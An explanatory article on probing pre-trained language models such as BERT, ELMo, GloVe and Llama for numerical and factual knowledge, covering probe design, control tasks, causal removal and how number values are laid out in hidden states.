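# Probing pre-trained language models for numerical, relational and factual knowledge

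## What probing for stored knowledge means

Probing means testing a trained language model to find out what information it holds, without retraining it. A language model learns by predicting missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. Information such as a country's capital, or the fact that 71 is larger than 68, makes many sentences easier to predict, so a model that predicts text well may have learned some of it without being taught it explicitly. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces it to about 2015, when researchers began to look for grammatical properties in the vectors that represent words. Later work turned to the size of numbers and to facts about the world.

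### Tokens, embeddings and pre-training

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a digit. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Google model of that name, which much of the early probing work relies on. The model has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and splits a rarer word such as "flightless" into two, "flight" and "less".

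The model has a vector for every token, called its embedding, which is a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT). The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from its current vector and those of the tokens around it. The vector for "71" starts out much the same in every text, but after a few layers it can differ between "71 euros" and "Route 71". Researchers usually call these later vectors hidden states. A final output layer turns a hidden state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

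The model's predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million. Pre-training sets them by hiding a token, comparing the model's probabilities with the actual token, and adjusting the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. BERT's training text contained about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, with no labels for facts or number values.

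BERT is a masked language model, which predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. In "The capital of [MASK] is Paris", for example, BERT can use the word "Paris" even though it comes after the blank. During pre-training, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens for prediction. They replaced 80% of these with [MASK] and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged, because [MASK] does not appear in the text used for fine-tuning.

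Left-to-right models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, predict each token using only the tokens before it. Given "The capital of France is", such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and "Paris" should get a high one. It would have little basis for filling in the BERT sentence, because only "The capital of" comes before the blank.

### Trained probes and cloze prompts

A trained probe is a small model that a researcher fits to the vectors of a large one. Suppose the question is whether BERT's embedding of "71" carries the value 71. The researcher collects the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 99 and freezes them, so that nothing in the later steps can change BERT itself. Twenty of the numbers, 71 among them, go into a test set. On the remaining eighty the researcher fits a linear function,

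value ≈ w · h + b,

where h is the embedding, w a list of weights of the same length and b a constant. The fitting chooses w and b to bring the predictions as close as possible to the true values. Only then does the probe receive the embedding of "71". An output of 70.2 would suggest that the embedding carries information about size. An output of 23 would suggest that it does not, or at least not in a form that a linear function can read. (Both outputs are invented; Eric Wallace and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2019.)

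The probe has to be tested on held-out numbers because a linear function with 768 adjustable weights can reproduce all eighty training values even when the vectors are random noise. A good fit on the training numbers therefore doesn't show that the vectors encode numerical value.

A cloze prompt works without any second model. It is a sentence with a blank, and the researcher reads off what the model itself puts there. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, describe the procedure with the example "Dante was born in [MASK]". It starts from a fact triple, a fact in the form of subject, relation and object: (Dante, born in, Florence). A template, here "[X] was born in [MASK]", turns any triple of that relation into a prompt once the subject takes the place of X. The frozen model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank, and the prediction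 is the token with the highest one:

ô = the token o that maximises P([MASK] = o | prompt).

If ô is "Florence", the researcher counts the fact as retrieved. Many studies also give credit when the right answer is among the model's top k predictions, according to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021). The same test works for a left-to-right model if the blank is at the end. The researcher supplies "Dante was born in" and reads the next token. Fabio Petroni and colleagues made the cloze prompt a standard test for facts in 2019 with the LAMA probe.

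Researchers can apply a trained probe to any layer and use it to test for information that the output seldom expresses directly, such as a position on a number scale. But the probe has its own parameters, which learn from the training examples, so a right answer may partly reflect what the probe learned. A handwritten cloze prompt adds no parameters, so a right answer has to come from the pre-trained model, though it may be a lucky guess. A wrong answer may mean either that the model lacks the fact or that the prompt's wording failed to elicit it. If an algorithm tunes the prompt on example facts, the prompt can also learn from those examples, as a probe does.

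### Control tasks and selectivity

The standard worry about trained probes is that a high score may come from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a vector still contains everything about its input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. Even an embedding that only identifies the token "71" would be enough, because the probe could work as a lookup table.

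Their remedy is a control task, a copy of the real task with meaningless labels. Each word in the vocabulary gets one label at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. The same kind of probe then trains on both versions, and the comparison gives its selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose the real task is to tell nouns from verbs. For the control task, coin tosses label "dog", "river" and "eat" as verbs and "sing" as a noun, and each word keeps its label throughout the training and test sentences. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can score above chance only by identifying each word from its vector and memorising its label. Suppose probe A gets 95% of the real labels and 60% of the random ones right, while probe B gets 96% and 92%. Their selectivities are then 35 and 4 points. B has the higher raw score, but it memorises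 arbitrary labels so well that its 96% is weak evidence that the vectors separate nouns from verbs. A's 95% is much stronger evidence because A is far worse at memorising labels.

Hewitt and Liang found almost exactly this pattern. They probed ELMo, a model slightly older than BERT, for 45 part-of-speech tags in English sentences. The table shows some of their results in percent. The control scores in its last two rows were calculated by subtraction.

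| Probe | Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network on ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

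The larger probe gains a tenth of a point of accuracy on the real tags but loses more than 21 points of selectivity. Shrinking it to 10 units recovers over half of the lost selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. The bottom row is a random control, which runs the same probe on an untrained or scrambled model. ELMo's second layer barely beats the untrained network on accuracy (96.6 against 96.3), but the selectivity scores indicate that the probe on the untrained network relies much more on word identity. The small accuracy gap is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing about parts of speech.

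Control tasks detect probes that memorise words, so they work only when the same words occur in both the training and the test data. If a number such as "71" appears only in the test data, a number probe cannot have memorised a random label for it and would score at chance on any control task of this type. A random control is more useful in that case.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, although in real language it can be either. They argue that this makes the task rather trivial and best solved by pure memorisation. They instead compare the information in the vectors with the information left after deliberately transforming them, although Belinkov cites later work that found this criterion almost equivalent to selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic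 Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the length of the shortest code that can transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors, which accounts for both the probe's complexity and its accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a more awkward case, in which a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags. The probe ranked worst in the comparison by selectivity but best in the paper's other experiments. Hewitt and Liang's measure assumes that all success on random labels comes from the probe, which can be wrong. Researchers still use selectivity, with controls designed for the shortcut they suspect. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning, because position alone could have revealed the answer.

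### Decodable, used and stated

Even a probe that passes every control supports only the claim that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the vectors of new items. The model may not use the information or give it in its output. If the model does use it, removing it should change the model's predictions. For "71", a linear probe tests whether the value is decodable. Erasing size from the vectors and then prompting the model for the larger of 71 and 68 would test whether the model uses it. Prompting with the vectors intact tests whether the model gives the information in its output.

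In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the grammatical information that probes find in its vectors. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property, then removed the directions it relied on from the vectors. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then used BERT's output layer to predict words from the altered vectors. As a check, they also removed the same number of directions at random.

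Removing information about detailed part-of-speech tags reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%, compared with 56.47% after the random removal. A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the same answer, but removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. These figures come from text in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was masked, as in most of pre-training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so calling it "unused" is slightly too strong.

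The removal method also affects the result. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), removing one property with Elazar and colleagues' procedure lowered accuracy on masked words from 56.98% to 16.96%, but random removal lowered it even further. LEACE, a technique that aims to alter the vectors as little as possible, lowered accuracy only to 48.20%. This smaller effect is more believable because LEACE's random counterpart did almost no harm.

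A model can also use only part of the information a probe detects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B, and split the model's hidden states into many small features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. This result covers one model and one task, but it suggests that a probe can combine information the model uses with information it mostly doesn't use.

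Probes can recover correct answers that the model itself fails to give. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested probes on cases the model had got wrong. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared probes with Llama 3.1 8B's written answers at labelling queries by the capabilities they require. The probes got all three labels right for 94.02% of queries, while the written answers did so for 68.04%. Some of that difference may be due to training, since the probes were trained on labelled data and the model had only four examples in its prompt.

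*Learning to Read Out* (2026) proposes an explanation for how a probe can find information that doesn't affect a model's answer. The output layer reads a hidden state along particular directions, while a probe can find information along others. The paper reports this in the early training of Pythia, a family of open models, where a probe could tell singular from plural subjects before the model's predictions reflected the difference.

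*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one. Knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. If "Paris" outscores London and Rome but not Lyon as the capital of France, the share is two thirds. Scores based on the model's token probabilities measure external knowledge, while scores based on its hidden states, usually computed by a trained probe, measure internal knowledge. A model has hidden knowledge when an internal score measures clearly more knowledge than every external one. Because a probe might learn a fact from its own training data, *Inside-Out* requires that it never train on the fact being tested.

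## Reading numbers from word embeddings

*Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tries to explain an odd result on *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a reading test with 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages. Many of the passages summarize American football games, and many of the questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic, for example "How many yards was the longest field goal?" Crowd workers wrote the questions and could submit only those that an older reading system got wrong.

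DROP scores answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. An answer with the wrong number gets zero. People scored 96.4, and the best existing system, which used BERT, scored 32.7. Dua and colleagues then built NAQANet, which scored 47.0. It can copy an answer from the passage or the question, choose a count from 0 to 9, or choose whether to add, subtract or ignore each number in the passage, after which ordinary arithmetic gives the result.

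### The puzzle of NAQANet

NAQANet scored 49.2 F1 overall on the development set, but Wallace and colleagues found much higher scores on questions that depend on the size of numbers. It reached 89.0 on 477 either-or comparisons, such as which of two countries exports more, and 67.7 on 861 superlative questions, such as the one about the longest field goal. The 89.0 slightly overstates the model's ability, because either-or questions name both candidates and guessing would get about half of them right. On comparisons that don't name two candidates, NAQANet scored 49.8. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the superlative score, because a football summary may contain half a dozen distances.

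Nothing in NAQANet's design represents the size of a number, and the model doesn't need that information for subtraction questions. If a passage dates one Super Bowl to 1997 and a later one to 2003, the model can use the surrounding words to put a minus before 1997 and a plus before 2003. But to find the longest field goal, it has to treat 53 as more than 24. It was trained only on questions and answers, and its input for each word was a GloVe vector (explained below) joined to the output of a small network that reads characters. Information about size therefore had to reach the model through those vectors.

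A stress test showed how far this went. For each passage, Wallace and colleagues drew one random integer and added it to every number or multiplied every number by it, so the longest field goal stayed the longest. They made the change in the model's input vectors and left the text alone, which kept the original answers valid. Adding between 1 and 20 lowered the superlative score from 67.7 to 64.1. Multiplying by 2 to 10 lowered it to 39.3, and multiplying by still larger factors lowered it to 32.0, a loss of 35.7 points. (The paper's table gives the range of these larger factors as 11 to 100, while its text gives 11 to 200.)

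The drop could mean that the embeddings of large numbers carry little information about size, or that the layers above them cannot handle values absent from the training data. To study the embeddings separately, Wallace and colleagues extracted them from the reading model and trained probes on them.

### Three tasks for a probe

The researchers trained probes to decode a number's value, add two numbers and find the largest number in a list. For each task, they chose a range of integers, such as 0 to 9,999, shuffled it, and used 80% of the numbers for training and 20% for testing. They repeated this with five shuffles, using the same five for every kind of embedding.

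In the decoding task, the probe receives one embedding and outputs a value. Wallace and colleagues used both a linear function, as in the example of "71" above, and a network with three layers, which can also fit curved relationships. Training minimises the mean squared error, and the reported score is its square root:

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (predicted value − true value)² ).

RMSE is in the same units as the numbers, so a score of 3 means that the probe typically misses by about 3.

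The addition probe is another three-layer network trained with squared error. It takes the concatenated embeddings of two numbers and predicts the numbers' sum. The training targets are the sums only, not the values of the individual numbers. Both numbers in a test pair come from the test set.

In the list task, the probe receives the embeddings of five numbers and predicts the position of the largest. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, turns the embeddings into five scores, one for each position, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct position. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

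Wallace and colleagues first drew the five numbers at random from the whole range. Such numbers usually lie far apart, which makes the task easy. They therefore built lists of close numbers by picking a number, adding a small random amount and rounding to the nearest number in the training or test set. The random amount had a variance of 0.01 times the size of the range. For the range 0 to 9,999, the variance is 100 and a typical shift is 10, so a list might contain 4,305, 4,312, 4,319, 4,326 and 4,331.

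### What the probes recovered

Wallace and colleagues compared several kinds of embedding. GloVe and word2vec, two older methods, give each word a single vector regardless of the sentence, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. Both treat "71" as an indivisible word. ELMo builds its vectors from characters, using a convolutional network (CNN) that slides small filters along a word's spelling. BERT works with words and parts of words.

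The researchers also trained two character networks, a CNN and an LSTM, together with the probe to show what a network can learn about numbers from the task itself. For contrast, they gave the probe random vectors, or the outputs of character networks with random weights. The "value itself" row uses an embedding containing only the number's value on a logarithmic scale.

The table gives averages over the five shuffles. List scores are the share of correct answers. The others are RMSE, where lower is better.

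| Embedding | List, 0–99 | List, 0–999 | List, 0–9,999 | Decoding, 0–99 | Decoding, 0–9,999 | Addition, 0–9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 29.86 | 2,882.62 | 4,389.39 |
| Untrained character CNN | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 2.64 | 44.40 | 69.14 |
| Untrained character LSTM | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 7.61 | 210.34 | 510.19 |
| Value itself | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.20 | 275.50 | 654.33 |
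| word2vec | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 2.34 | 333.47 | 210.07 |
| GloVe | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 2.23 | 174.21 | 180.31 |
| ELMo | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.35 | 62.20 | 45.71 |
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 3.21 | 431.78 | 454.78 |
| Character CNN trained on the task | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 2.50 | 11.57 | 15.09 |
| Character LSTM trained on the task | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.55 | 18.33 | 25.37 |

Probes predict numbers far more accurately from every pre-trained embedding than from random vectors. For numbers between 0 and 99, they are off by only 2 or 3. Even the linear probe does well between 0 and 50, with an RMSE of 1.20 on ELMo and 3.23 on BERT, compared with 13.86 on random vectors. On wider ranges, the linear probe is less accurate than the three-layer network. For numbers up to 999, its RMSE on BERT is 64.42, compared with 29.00 for the network.

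In the "value itself" row, the probe receives the number it has to decode, yet its error on the widest range is still 275.50, with a standard deviation of 136 across shuffles. Wallace and colleagues tried several other network designs and had trouble training any of them on large ranges. A poor score can therefore result from the probe's limitations, which may account for some of BERT's error of 432. Researchers later recovered more numerical information from number vectors with probes built on sine waves.

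The addition scores support the same conclusion. With GloVe's vectors, the error on numbers below 100 is 2.23 for decoding one number but 0.80 for adding two. If 2.23 were the best a probe could do at reading these vectors, the addition error should be larger. A likely reason for the lower addition error is the amount of training data, since the decoding probe trains on 80 numbers and the addition probe trains on thousands of pairs of those numbers. In this range, addition gives a lower error than decoding for every embedding except BERT and the random vectors.

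Wallace and colleagues later published a simplified version of their code, which they say gives somewhat different numbers but the same trends. They also warn that single runs vary a lot and recommend lightly tuning the probe for each embedding, so small gaps in the table mean little.

### A good estimate and a wrong order

BERT's scores on the widest range seem to contradict each other. The decoding probe recovers most of the information about size, but the list probe finds the largest of five numbers only 52% of the time.

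An RMSE means little until it is compared with a guess. Someone who knows nothing about a number between 0 and 9,999 does best by always answering with the mean, 4,999.5. For N equally likely integers in a row, the RMSE of that guess is

√((N² − 1)/12),

which comes to about 2,887 for N = 10,000. The probe on random vectors scores 2,883, so it has learned essentially nothing. The share of the variance that a probe explains is 1 minus the squared ratio of its error to this guess. For BERT:

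1 − (432/2,887)² ≈ 0.98.

A figure of 98% is easy to reach on such a wide range. A probe that could read only the thousands digit of a number would answer about 4,500 for everything from 4,000 to 4,999. Its RMSE would be about 289, lower than BERT's, and it would explain 99% of the variance, yet it would give the same answer for all five numbers in the list from 4,305 to 4,331.

The list task requires much finer distinctions. Suppose that a probe decodes the five numbers as follows (the estimates are invented, with errors of a few hundred, as is typical for BERT):

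| True value | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 4,305 | 4,650 |
| 4,312 | 4,020 |
| 4,319 | 4,810 |
| 4,326 | 3,900 |
| 4,331 | 4,230 |

Every estimate differs from its target by at most 5% of the full range. But the true values differ from each other by only about 10, and the errors are about forty times as large. The highest estimate belongs to 4,319, so using these estimates to pick the largest number would give the wrong answer.

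If BERT's errors were unrelated from one number to the next, this method would find the maximum only about 21% of the time, barely better than guessing. BERT reaches 52%, probably because neighbouring numbers share part of their error. If a probe places all five numbers 400 too high, for example, their order stays the same. The list probe is also a separate network trained on comparisons, so it may detect small differences that the decoding probe misses.

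For the same reason, variance explained barely differs between the embeddings. By this calculation, GloVe reaches 99.6% and ELMo 99.95% on the widest range, while their list scores are 0.72 and 0.76. The list score is more informative for tasks such as finding the longest field goal.

### How a model divides a number

Wallace and colleagues suspect that BERT's difficulty comes from how it splits numbers into tokens. It keeps some numbers whole and breaks others into pieces, and two numbers of nearly the same size can break in different places. For example, "4200" might be a single token with its own embedding, while "4201" becomes "420" and "1", which also occur in other numbers. The vectors for the two numbers may then have little in common, although the numbers differ by only 1. This problem is much less likely to arise below 100, where BERT gets 95% of the lists right.

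A character network always receives the digits one by one, which helps only if it can tell which digit stands for what. Many programs bring words to equal length by adding blank symbols on the right. Written with ∅ for a blank, 11 and 110 become

11∅∅∅
110∅∅

and the first 1 is in the same position in both, although it means ten in one number and a hundred in the other. With the blanks on the left, the digits line up by place value:

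∅∅∅11
∅∅110

Wallace and colleagues found that this change greatly reduced the test error of their character CNNs.

BERT also had difficulty with decimals. Half of the lists in the decimal test repeated one whole number with different decimals, such as 15.3, 15.6, 15.1, 15.8 and 15.2, so the probe had to use the digits after the point. For numbers up to 99.9, ELMo scored 0.91 and BERT 0.82. For numbers up to 999.9, ELMo's score fell to 0.59 and BERT's to 0.51.

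Spelling the numbers out in words changes the ranking, which supports the idea that ELMo benefits from digits. On lists from "zero" to "ninety-nine", word2vec scored 0.91 and GloVe 0.90, much the same as with digits, but ELMo fell from 0.98 to 0.82 and BERT from 0.95 to 0.66. ELMo loses its advantage because the letters of "nineteen" and "twenty" don't show that the two numbers are neighbours. *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2020) tested number words in several languages and found the embeddings of BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and XLM, mostly insufficient for comparing the numbers' sizes accurately.

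### Numbers outside the training range

The tests so far used numbers from inside the probe's training range, a setting known as interpolation. Because NAQANet failed on numbers outside its usual range, Wallace and colleagues also tested extrapolation. They trained decoding probes on 80% of the integers from −500 to 500 and applied them to numbers from −2,000 to 2,000. Inside the training range, the predictions followed the true values. Outside that range, the predictions from BERT mostly stayed near 500 for large numbers, while those from word2vec fell almost steadily as the true number rose.

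For the list task, the probes trained on numbers from 0 to 150 and then received lists of larger numbers:

| Embedding | 151–160 | 151–180 | 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| GloVe | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| BERT | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| ELMo | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Untrained character CNN | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Character LSTM trained on the task | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

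The GloVe probe's accuracy drops to chance just past 150, although GloVe probes trained on wider ranges do well on numbers in the hundreds. So the vectors for 151 to 200 must contain information about size that this probe cannot use. A probe learns from its training numbers which directions in the vectors matter, but its training includes no information about how those directions continue for larger numbers. The character networks have an advantage here because 163 consists of digits that already appeared in the training numbers.

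Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes such failures to neural networks in general. The same may apply to NAQANet, whose upper layers had learned from passages with mostly modest numbers. When Wallace and colleagues added a copy of each comparative and superlative training example with its numbers scaled up, NAQANet's F1 on superlatives with large numbers doubled. The test numbers had been changed more than those in the added examples, so the gain extended somewhat beyond the range of the new data. However, the result doesn't show which part of the model caused the failures, because training also adjusts NAQANet's character network.

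### What an untrained network already provides

The untrained character CNN in the main table had random weights, yet it scored 0.84 on the widest list task, while ELMo, the best of the pre-trained models, scored 0.76. The standard deviations are 0.03 and 0.04, so the difference is unlikely to come from the shuffles alone. The untrained network also had a lower error on decoding, at 44.40 against 62.20.

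An untrained network can do this because a number's digits already determine its value. The random filters turn each digit into a fixed pattern, and numbers with similar digits get similar vectors. From 8,000 training numbers, the probe can learn how much changing each digit changes the value. The score therefore mostly measures how well the vector preserves the digits and their order. This information is useful to a model, but it isn't knowledge learned from text, and a control task would not have revealed the difference.

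ELMo's high scores are weak evidence about the effect of pre-training. ELMo matches the untrained CNN on the two narrower list tasks and does worse on the widest. It does better on addition, with an error of 45.71 against 69.14, but both figures vary by about 20 between shuffles. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained CNN is not a copy of ELMo with random weights, and it might have suited numbers better from the start. Wallace and colleagues attribute much of the result to the design of character CNNs, which they call the likely cause of ELMo's lead over BERT.

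The evidence is much stronger for GloVe and word2vec, which treat every number as a separate word and have no access to its digits. The right baseline for them is therefore random vectors. GloVe scores 0.72 on the widest list task and random vectors score 0.21, so the difference must come from the text GloVe trained on. BERT is harder to judge because it splits numbers into pieces that show some of the digits even without training, and the experiments did not include an untrained BERT. Its score of 0.52 on the same task is slightly below the untrained LSTM's 0.55.

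The untrained network also bears on the original puzzle. Wallace and colleagues probed the embeddings from the trained NAQANet, with and without their GloVe part. The character CNN alone scored 0.82 on the widest list task, and adding GloVe lowered this to 0.72. After training on DROP, the CNN therefore did about as well on that task as an untrained one, although its decoding error was somewhat lower (35.39 against 44.40). NAQANet may have needed to learn little about numbers beyond how to compare their digits.

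### Measuring distances without a probe

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*, did without a trained probe and tested the distances between vectors directly. If embeddings reflect size, the vector of 3 should be closer to that of 4 than to that of a more distant number. Each of their tests takes a number x, its nearest neighbour in value x⁺ and some other number x⁻, and counts as passed if

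similarity(x, x⁺) > similarity(x, x⁻).

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Each test checks whether the vector for 3 is more similar to the vector for 4 than to the vectors for other numbers, and its difficulty depends on which other numbers are used. The broad test uses the number furthest from 3, here 1,000,000. The strict test uses the second-nearest number, 5. The one-against-all test uses every other number.

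The table shows some of their results in percent, for 2,260 tests of each type. FastText and SkipGram are word-vector methods of the same generation as GloVe. SkipGram is a version of word2vec, and FastText extends it with groups of characters.

| Vectors | One against all | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04 | 49.82 | 49.34 |
| GloVe, 300 dimensions, 6 billion words | 18.41 | 62.92 | 83.98 |
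| FastText, Wikipedia | 13.94 | 59.96 | 96.15 |
| SkipGram, window of 5 words | 8.85 | 55.40 | 96.42 |

The vectors separate very small numbers from very large ones but do only slightly better than chance on neighbouring numbers. Naik and colleagues conclude that the embeddings capture only an approximate notion of size. They also retrained the three methods on two samples of text, one containing only sentences with numbers, but the extra numbers made no significant difference.

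To find out what the word vectors had learned from, researchers looked at the words that follow numbers in a million sentences. Small numbers often come before the names of months or a percent sign, since days of the month stop at 31 and percentages usually at 100. Numbers above 500 more often come before words such as "census" and "election", because many of them are years. Even larger numbers occur with "ZIP" in postal codes, "block" in street addresses, or "refugees". Contexts like these would help a model tell 12 from 125,000, but would be much less help in telling 4,312 from 4,319.

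The probes of Wallace and colleagues found finer information in word vectors than this. One reason is that cosine similarity uses the whole vector. The embedding of "1984" also encodes information unrelated to its size, such as its frequent use as a year, and this affects its distance to other vectors. A trained probe can use only the few directions that encode size. Naik and colleagues did something closer to probing when they predicted each number's value from those of its nearest neighbours in the vector space. These predictions explained 83% of the variance for the best GloVe vectors and 12% for the worst, much less than the probes achieved, though on a different set of numbers.

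The distance tests also depend on an arbitrary choice of distance measure. Naik and colleagues report similar results when they replace cosine with straight-line distance. This is true for most vectors, but one version of GloVe fell from 91.86% to 55.09% on the broad test, close to chance. The choice between distance tests and probing can also change how well the same kind of embedding appears to work. In *Learning Numeral Embeddings* (2020), vectors that explicitly contain a compressed form of the number's size did best on tests of size modelled on Naik and colleagues'. In the probing experiments, an embedding made of the value alone did worse than GloVe on the widest list task, because the probe had trouble learning from it.

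Naik and colleagues also tested whether the vectors connect "3" with "three". Except for GloVe on the broad test, no embedding did significantly better than random vectors. SkipGram passed only 14% of the broad tests, usually placing a numeral like "3" closer to a word like "billion" than to "three". *Learning Numeral Embeddings* reports much better results for one simple method on its own version of the test, and attributes them to number words being frequent enough for their vectors to be well trained.

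Which method is more relevant depends on how a system uses the vectors. NAQANet has trained layers on top of its embeddings that can pick out the directions that encode a number's size, as a probe does. A search engine that ranks documents by vector similarity has no such layers, so it depends on the distances between vectors.

Both groups tested numbers in isolation. This makes no difference for GloVe and word2vec, which give a word the same vector in every context. Wallace and colleagues worried that BERT and ELMo might behave strangely on a bare number because these models were trained on sentences. The multilingual study suggests that isolation did not harm BERT's results, since its probes did at least as well on bare numbers as on numbers inside sentences. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) nevertheless argues for testing numbers in context, because real applications rarely handle them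 alone, and tests much larger embedding models from the Qwen and Mistral families in this way.

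## How number values are laid out in later language models

A trained probe recovers only patterns that its formula can express. The linear probe of 2019 computes a weighted sum, so it works well if a number's vector moves steadily in one direction as the number grows. If a model stores the digits of 4,312 separately, or stores numbers as positions on several circles, a weighted sum can be badly wrong even when the vector identifies the number exactly. From 2024 on, researchers proposed all three layouts for left-to-right models, and much of their disagreement came from using probes with different formulas.

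### Value along a line

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, argued for the simplest layout, a linear one. They gave three open models, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. At each layer they fitted a linear probe to the base-2 logarithm of the number, because the raw numbers span too wide a range for stable fitting. The probe's outputs correlated strongly with the true values at every layer. A probe with an extra layer did no better, which the researchers took as evidence that the encoding is linear or nearly so.

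At every layer, however, fewer than half of the estimates fell within 1% of the true number. Like BERT's 98% of variance explained, the strong correlation is weak evidence of precision, because a probe that could read only the number of digits would reach about 99% on such a wide range. In the first layer of Llama 2, the probe's output mostly followed the length of the number. The middle layers gave much better estimates, but still not the exact values that correct addition requires.

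### One circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes that models make. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, where the correct answer is 833, models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. A model that stored values along a line, with some noise, would instead mostly miss by small amounts.

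Levy and Geva therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. It maps the hidden state to two coordinates, and its target for a digit t is a point on a circle:

circle(t) = ( cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10) ).

The ten digits lie 36° apart on a circle, with 9 next to 0. The researchers trained these probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on 200 others. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, the figure was below 20%. A probe that placed the whole value on one circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. That test is much stricter, though, because 2,000 positions on a circle are only 0.18° apart.

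Mistral splits every number into single digits, so a digit-wise layout is unsurprising. Llama 3 has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, and nothing in the token "375" shows that it contains a 7, so the model must have learned that from how people use numbers in text.

### Writing 37 as waves

The circle for the last digit is a wave with a period of 10, since it returns to its starting point every ten numbers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model that they had fine-tuned on addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, then fitted a formula to the hidden states of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B that combines a straight line with waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100:

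h(a) ≈ C · [ a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ].

Here a is the number, h(a) is the hidden state, and C is a matrix that maps the nine quantities into the model's vector space. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix, because a circle stretched along a line forms a helix.

To find the angle of 37 on each circle, divide 37 by the period, multiply by 360° and remove any whole turns:

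| Period | Angle | Cosine | Sine | What the pair reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | −1 | 0 | The number is odd |
| 5 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | Dividing by 5 leaves 2 |
| 10 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 | The last digit is 7 |
| 100 | 133.2° | −0.68 | 0.73 | The number is near 37 on a scale from 0 to 99 |

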